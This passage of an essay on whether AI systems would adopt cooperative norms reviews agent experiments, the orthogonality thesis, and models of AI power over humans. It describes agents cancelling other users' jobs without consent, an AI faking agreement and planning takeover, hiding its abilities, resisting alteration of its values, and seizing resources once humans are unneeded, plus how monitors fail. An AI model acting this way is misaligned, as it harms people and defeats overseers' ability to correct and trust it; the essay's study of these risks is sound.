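| Fully booked clinic | 70.5 | 84.3 | 65.3 | 74.2 |

In the remaining setting, agents arranged group meals and trips, and one user made a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as separate agents did.

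No agent had to be malicious for this to happen. With the computing budget, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. With the group orders, someone nearly always told the agent placing the order about the special request, but about half the time that agent ordered before the message arrived.

Total gains may be a poor way to judge norms. Agents running OpenAI's and Alibaba's models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually produced more value than other runs of the same scenario. This doesn't prove that the interference caused the gain, but a system that scored norms by output alone might well conclude that agents should be free to cancel one another's work, even though the users who lost jobs would probably object.

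Paliskara and colleagues also tested new rules. In the clinic, they told agents never to offer an urgent patient an alternative to a same-day visit, to act on information from other callers, and to book before ending the call. Success rose to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5, well above the coordinators' rates. Adding an agent to direct the others helped with the computing budget at every group size. But when they reran failed group orders with one agent in charge of checkout, Opus 5 honoured the request in 47% of them, hardly better than the 46% when they changed nothing. Software that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages raised the figure to 73%. Ostrom likewise found that no specific rule suited every community managing forests or canals.

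Unlike historians, researchers running experiments like these can change one rule, hold everything else fixed, run the same society twenty times and keep a record of the failures. The results can refute the claim that a rule will work as long as everyone means well, and they can suggest rules worth trying on people.

Inferring anything about human societies is much harder. The agents don't get hungry, grow old or raise children, and a run that covers one night or one morning can't show what an inheritance rule does over a century. The agents are also far more alike than people are. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that could complete up to eight jobs. Groups running a model called Sol completed 5.12 jobs on average when all nine prompts contained the same number, and 7.25 when the numbers differed.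 The researchers used the same full set of prompts in both conditions and changed only how they distributed them among groups. Presumably agents with identical prompts tend to make the same choice and get in one another's way, a problem that nine human neighbours would rarely have.

The agents have also read what humans have written about sharing and fairness. If they settle on taking turns, they may be repeating something they read, so their agreement with us is not independent evidence that taking turns is right.

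People also behave differently when AI is involved. *Cooperation and coordination when others may use AI* (Kube, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants who couldn't use AI contributed less to a common pool if they knew that others in their group might consult it. A simulation containing only agents couldn't have shown this effect. Someone also has to decide how outcomes are scored in all such simulations. Paliskara and colleagues assigned a value to every job in advance, so their results show which rules serve that standard, but not whether the standard is right.

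### Making stability the target

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops tracking what we care about once people or machines start aiming at the measure. Suppose a city government tells an AI system to make the city more stable, and measures stability by the number of protests. The system could spend its budget on repairing the water supply in the poor districts, which would cut protests from 100 a year to 60, or on a permit system so slow that only 20 protests a year go ahead. It chooses the permit system because that leaves fewer protests. A low number of protests may have been a fair sign of decent treatment in the past, but it stops being one when the system tries this hard to reduce the number.

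Adding measures of health, trust and trade would make this kind of cheating harder. Waldner suggests keeping a system within an acceptable region of many dimensions instead of maximising one number, but concedes that this might only move the problem. The stability view has a special difficulty because a right norm has to work across a range of conditions, most of which haven't occurred yet. Whatever the city measures will therefore be closer to present calm than to stability.

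A system could also entrench the institutions it learned from. In the model where custom gives dark-eyed agents 70 and light-eyed agents 30, an AI adviser that aimed to make bargains succeed would tell a light-eyed woman to ask for 30. It would give every other light-eyed person the same advice, so too few of them would ever insist on half for dark-eyed agents to have a reason to change.

Uniform advice would also make it harder for people to learn better norms. Sterelny and Fraser think people do this partly by watching neighbours who live differently, and there would be fewer such neighbours if everyone consulted the same system. Waldner adds that early mistakes could persist in later systems, because developers copy and build on older models. Engineers can reduce this danger by keeping a system's moral component separate and easy to replace, as Waldner recommends, but they would still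 need a way to notice its errors.

### If the theory is false

The canal association's adviser might have the wrong theory of morality. Worley asks which assumption about moral facts would do the least harm if it were wrong. Rejecting a safe design wastes time, but trusting an unsafe one could be catastrophic, so Worley would reject many safe designs to avoid trusting a single unsafe one.

In Worley's example, Alice wants cake and wants nobody else to have any, and Bob feels the same about pie. Giving Alice the cake and Bob the pie would satisfy both. But suppose there are no moral facts and an AI system believes that the Golden Rule is one. It may reason that Alice can't really want cake, since she doesn't want others to eat it, and take hers away. If moral facts do exist, a system that denies them makes a milder mistake, because the facts have probably influenced what people value, and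 the system will pick up some of them from people's values. A sceptical system can also pick them up this way, and it can change its mind, so Worley recommends scepticism.

A defender of the stability view loses less than one might expect by accepting this advice. If moral facts are facts about how norms affect people's lives, a sceptical system that tracks those effects will already have most of the relevant information. It could show the canal members the forecast of 60 households against 98 and let them vote again. They would then have the evidence they need if the stability view is true, without having had the view forced on them if it is false. The approach works less well when the people who would suffer have no vote, such as those who would fall ill from a town's toxic waste in three hundred years.

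Dale and Saad worry about a system that changes its values after hearing an evolutionary debunking argument like Street's. Teaching a system the stability view would teach it to reason in a similar way. It would learn, for example, that hostility to outsiders comes from group loyalty and often damages cooperation. After dropping that hostility, it might also drop the belief that friends and family matter specially, reasoning that this belief also began as tribalism. Hiding such arguments from a capable system probably wouldn't work, since it could find them online or reconstruct them.

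Dale and Saad conclude that a system should err on the side of changing its values too little, because a bad response to a debunking argument could make a safe system dangerous, while a correct response won't make a dangerous one safe. They propose a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which could act only when its members largely agreed. As a test, they suggest giving three copies of a language model different moral views and showing them fabricated evidence that we believe early death is bad for reasons unrelated to moral facts. The copies would then vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person doesn't exist. They would pass the test if at least one copy voted against the killing.

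This looks like a sensible check on sudden changes of mind, provided that the members think differently. Three copies of one model may share mistakes that no change of instructions removes. The parliament would also be slow to correct an existing injustice, and Dale and Saad acknowledge that they assume delay is less dangerous than action. A consensus rule would have stopped the Pennsylvania convention from taking the vote from black men in 1838, but it would also have let a single delegate stop a later convention from restoring it.

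## Would a highly capable AI adopt these norms by itself?

Engineers would have less to teach a highly capable AI if it could work out good norms and then kept to them. Expecting this involves three claims: the AI could discover which norms sustain cooperation, it would have a reason to follow them, and it would in fact follow them.

On the stability view, discovering these norms should be the easiest part, since a system that knew more economics and history than any human would probably predict the effects of an inheritance law better than we do. But a system can know what keeps cooperation going and still destroy it. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) had four copies of a language model draw money from a shared pool of $120. Whatever they left doubled after each round, up to the original $120, so together they could safely take $60 a round. When the copies had equal powers,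 most models kept the pool going for all twelve rounds. Borah then made one copy a king, who chose last and could take everything that remained. With GPT-4o-mini in every role, the pool collapsed within two rounds, although the same model picked a sustainable amount every time in a separate test.

That king also hurt itself, because it could have kept drawing from the pool. GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model, and a more capable king would probably avoid the mistake. But in sample runs where the pool survived, the kings played by two stronger models, GPT-4o and o3, took little until the final round, then took a large share when there were no later rounds to preserve the pool for.

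### Can any intelligence have any goal?

The *orthogonality thesis* is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A system could be enormously skilled in this sense and have counting the grains of sand on Boracay as its only final goal. The thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones people are likely to build.

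The orthogonality thesis can hold even if there are moral facts. If Hume was right that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, an AI that wants to count grains of sand could believe every moral truth and go on counting. Even if Hume was wrong, Bostrom points out, the AI's desire to count might be strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or it might plan brilliantly but lack some other faculty needed to grasp moral facts.

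*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that the thesis doesn't apply to language models, because they absorb human values from the same text that gives them their knowledge. This is a reasonable point about the values such systems start with, but it doesn't show that a more capable system, or one trained differently, would end up with the same values.

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that an AI far better than us at everything would also be better at ethics, and would therefore give up a foolish or murderous goal. Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that an AI built only to win at Go could understand perfectly well that killing everyone violates the Ten Commandments, but wouldn't care unless obeying them helped it win.

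Häggström thinks that moral truth could change the AI's goal only if three things held together:

- *Moral realism*: there is an objectively true morality.
- *Moral cognitivism*, in his sense: any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what that morality is.
- *Moral internalism*: any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows the true morality is compelled to act on it.

He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". The stability view supplies the realism, and it makes moral truths easier to learn than most theories do. But Railton, at least, rejects internalism. His knave knows that he is unjust and doesn't mind, and an AI could be the same. The moral commitments that Sterelny and Fraser describe evolved in humans, and an AI need not share them. So even if the stability view is true, that would not be enough to make an AI behave well.

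### Would it take the Psychopathy Pill?

*Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya, 2026) describes two ways an AI might come to share our values without being forced to. The AI might discover objective moral truths, much as it might discover a theorem. Even without such truths, any intelligent social beings might arrive at certain norms because those norms are stable strategies for cooperating and surviving. Sharks and dolphins similarly evolved streamlined bodies independently because they faced similar problems. Sekatskaya's example of such a norm is the rule against killing members of one's own group, since groups without it tend to die out.

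An AI could also inherit a moral sense from human writing and from its training. But an AI that controlled its own servers could delete that moral sense, whereas people can't rewire their brains at will. To explain why an AI might choose not to, Sekatskaya imagines a "Psychopathy Pill" that would make us stop caring about babies and perhaps enjoy killing them. We would refuse it even if we were offered a reward and knew we would suffer no bad consequences, because we would make the choice with the values we have now. An AI could refuse to delete its moral sense for the same reason.

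Her answer depends on demanding conditions. The AI must be a free agent with a stable character, and it must identify wholeheartedly with its human-friendly values. People must let it develop that character from within, and it must have legal rights, including protection against being altered without its consent. Otherwise, she expects it to fake agreement and plan a takeover.

The refusal is believable, but the same reasoning would lead an AI to keep bad values. Häggström describes a paperclip maximiser, an AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible, considering whether to care about ecosystems instead. It picks whichever option would lead to more paperclips, which is usually keeping its goal. An AI that doesn't care about people would likewise refuse to start caring. The pill example therefore helps explain how an AI might keep good values, but not how it would get them.

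Convergence doesn't fill that gap very well. An AI that follows a norm because it is a good strategy has a reason to drop it when the strategy stops working, whereas people refuse the pill because they care about babies for the babies' sake. Evolution did turn useful behaviour into real affection in humans, and training might do the same in an AI. But an AI that redesigned itself by calculating what was useful wouldn't need the affection. The legal protection is also risky, because people would have to grant it before they could be sure which values they were protecting.

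### When the stronger party stops needing the weaker

Sekatskaya expects convergence only where cooperation remains mutually beneficial. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) models what happens when cooperation stops benefiting both sides. In this model, an AI's goals are whatever the AI reliably acts to bring about.

In a simplified version, an AI that cares only about its own output arrives in a valley with 100 units of land and energy. The people there need 20 of those units to live as well as they did before. With their help, the AI produces 1 unit of output from each unit it keeps. If it takes all 100, they stop helping and it produces less from each unit.

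| AI's productivity without people, compared with its productivity with them | Output if it leaves people 20 units | Output if it takes everything | Most it would give up for their help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 80 | 30 | 70 |
| 60% | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| 80% | 80 | 80 | 20 |
| 90% | 80 | 90 | 10 |
| 100% | 80 | 100 | 0 |

Leaving people their 20 units stops being an equilibrium once the AI is more than 80% as productive without them as with them. If the AI can take everything after people have done a season's work, the limit falls to about 78%, assuming a 0.9 chance of another season. The limit depends on the share of output the AI would lose without people. How much the AI can produce makes no difference by itself, since making it a thousand times more productive would multiply its output by a thousand both with and without people.

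At 90%, the two sides might still make a deal, because the AI would be willing to leave people 10 units if that were enough to keep them working. The deal would be peaceful, and people might prefer it to a fight, but they would be worse off than before the AI came. A strong enough bargainer could push them down to that level even while depending heavily on them. If several identical groups could supply the same help, the AI could also make them compete with one another.

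People have some leverage besides their work. If they could destroy output worth 15 units, the limit in the example would rise from 80% to 95%. But if the AI's output grew tenfold and the damage they could do stayed the same, the limit would fall back to 81.5%. Growth could also help people by letting them live well on less. If they needed only 2 units, the limit would be 98%. But once the AI didn't need people and had nothing to fear from them, even 2 units would be a loss to it. Farmers fed horses and mules for centuries, but Mohseni notes that most of the American population of these animals disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

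All this assumes that the AI wants what people have. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the leading arguments don't establish the strong claim about power-seeking that warnings of catastrophe depend on. An AI with modest goals might leave people alone. That would be good news, but it would not be an example of an AI adopting norms because they sustain cooperation.

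### Would a stable society of AI systems include us?

AI systems that trade, share computers or divide up work would need norms among themselves, whatever they thought of people. Those norms could be very stable and still be bad for us. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques et al., 2026) stresses that greater capability doesn't by itself select a good pattern from the many stable ones. Its examples include sellers' pricing algorithms that learned to cooperate without communicating, keeping prices above the competitive level at customers' expense.

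Similarly, a rule against killing members of one's own group protects people only if AI systems count them as members. On Sterelny and Fraser's theory, norms that left nothing for humans might be the right ones for a group made up only of AI systems. Railton's standard rules this out because it counts everyone affected, but an AI that no longer needs people gains nothing by applying that standard to them. A powerful AI would therefore gain least from adopting the versions of the view that protect people most reliably.

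The economist Henry Thompson (2025) is more hopeful. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that even a selfish AI too strong to punish would often hold back. If people could move to a rival AI, the local one would lose by robbing them. If they were trapped, a patient AI would take only part of what they made each year, as a sensible autocrat taxes his subjects, because taking everything would leave less to take later. If the AI had no lasting stake in them, they could refuse to produce more than they needed to live on unless it paid in advance. The worst outcome would require a short-sighted AI that people could neither punish nor escape.

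This shows that strength alone need not lead to disaster. But each form of restraint works because the AI wants something that people will produce. In Mohseni's model, competition between AI systems can raise people's share no higher than the values in the table's last column, the last of which is zero.

The AI systems' need for one another might still protect people indirectly. Today's strongest system can expect stronger successors, so it has a reason to support a norm that the strong respect the weak. The systems could limit that norm to outdated AIs, which would demand less of them than including people. A defender could answer that one convenient exception makes further exceptions more likely, so a cautious system would prefer a norm without any. That is plausible, but it depends on the systems being worried enough about their own future to accept the extra burden of protecting people.

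Competition could also eliminate generous AI systems. Suppose some systems leave 20% of their resources for people, others leave nothing, and each kind spreads in proportion to what it keeps. If monitors catch half of the selfish systems and confiscate half of their resources, selfish systems lose 25% on average, more than the 20% that generous systems give up, so the generous ones spread faster. If monitors catch only 30%, the average loss is 15% and the selfish systems take over. If the monitors are drawn from the AI population and selfish monitors report nobody, even monitoring that would otherwise catch half of the selfish systems fails once more than a fifth of all systems are selfish.

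### Not knowing who is stronger

An AI might restrain itself because it can't be sure it is the strongest party. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, suggests that far more powerful beings may exist, such as older civilisations or whoever runs a simulation we live in, and that it would be prudent to respect their norms. Suppose an AI in the 90% row of the table thought that such a power might take everything from anyone who mistreated the weak. Restraint would bring it 80 units for certain, while robbing people would bring 90 or nothing. It would do better to hold back if it thought the chance of punishment was above one in nine.

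However, the AI would also have to believe that the stronger power objects to mistreating the weak, and Bostrom acknowledges that such norms might give more weight to the powerful. He notes that some prudential reasons depend on uncertainty, which may disappear as a civilisation learns more. The moral reasons would remain, but they would influence only an AI that already had moral motives.

Uncertainty can also lead to conflict. Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that humans and AI systems are especially likely to misjudge each other, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure. They would also struggle to make credible promises to each other. If people expect an AI's terms to get worse as it grows stronger, they have a reason to halt its development while they can. A capable AI that expects this has a reason to hide its abilities, even if it means well.

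### Values acquired before power

If several sets of goals are stable under reflection, an AI's starting point may determine which it ends up with. Häggström raises this as a possibility between orthogonality, where almost any goal could last, and the Tall Order, where only one could. The values an AI learns while it is still weak would then be very important, and the reasoning behind the pill suggests that it would try to keep them.

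Those values would also have to be strong. In Mohseni's model, an AI gives human welfare a weight *a* between 0 and 1, and its own output the remaining weight. When it no longer needs people, it will leave them as well off as they were before only if

*a* ≥ *kx*/(*kx* + *b*),

where *k* is its output per unit when all the resources count as one unit, *x* is the share people need, and *b* is their welfare before AI. With *x* at 0.2 and *b* at 0.63, the minimum weight is 0.24 when *k* is 1, 0.76 when *k* is 10 and 0.97 when *k* is 100. The exact figures depend on how one measures welfare against output, and an AI whose goals could be satisfied would need to care less. But if it could always use more, mild goodwill would not be enough.

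An AI might even acquire such values for selfish reasons. Bostrom points out that if others can inspect an agent's goals, it may get better deals by making promise-keeping one of its final goals. In Häggström's example, a stronger AI that can read the paperclip maximiser's code offers it a mountain of paperclips in return for switching its goal to preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser refuses, the stronger AI will destroy it and every paperclip it can find. The maximiser accepts because that leads to more paperclips, and it then has the same reason to protect its new goal as it had to protect the old one.

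While an AI still needs partners, it has a selfish reason to make cooperative norms its own, and once it has done so, it has a reason to keep them even after it no longer needs partners. This seems the most promising way for an AI to adopt the norms by itself, because it doesn't require moral facts to motivate anyone. But the AI's partners have to be able to check that the change is real. Goldstein lists the difficulty of interpreting AI systems among the things that could cause conflict, and as long as people can't tell what an AI's goals are, it could get the same deal by pretending to have adopted the norms.
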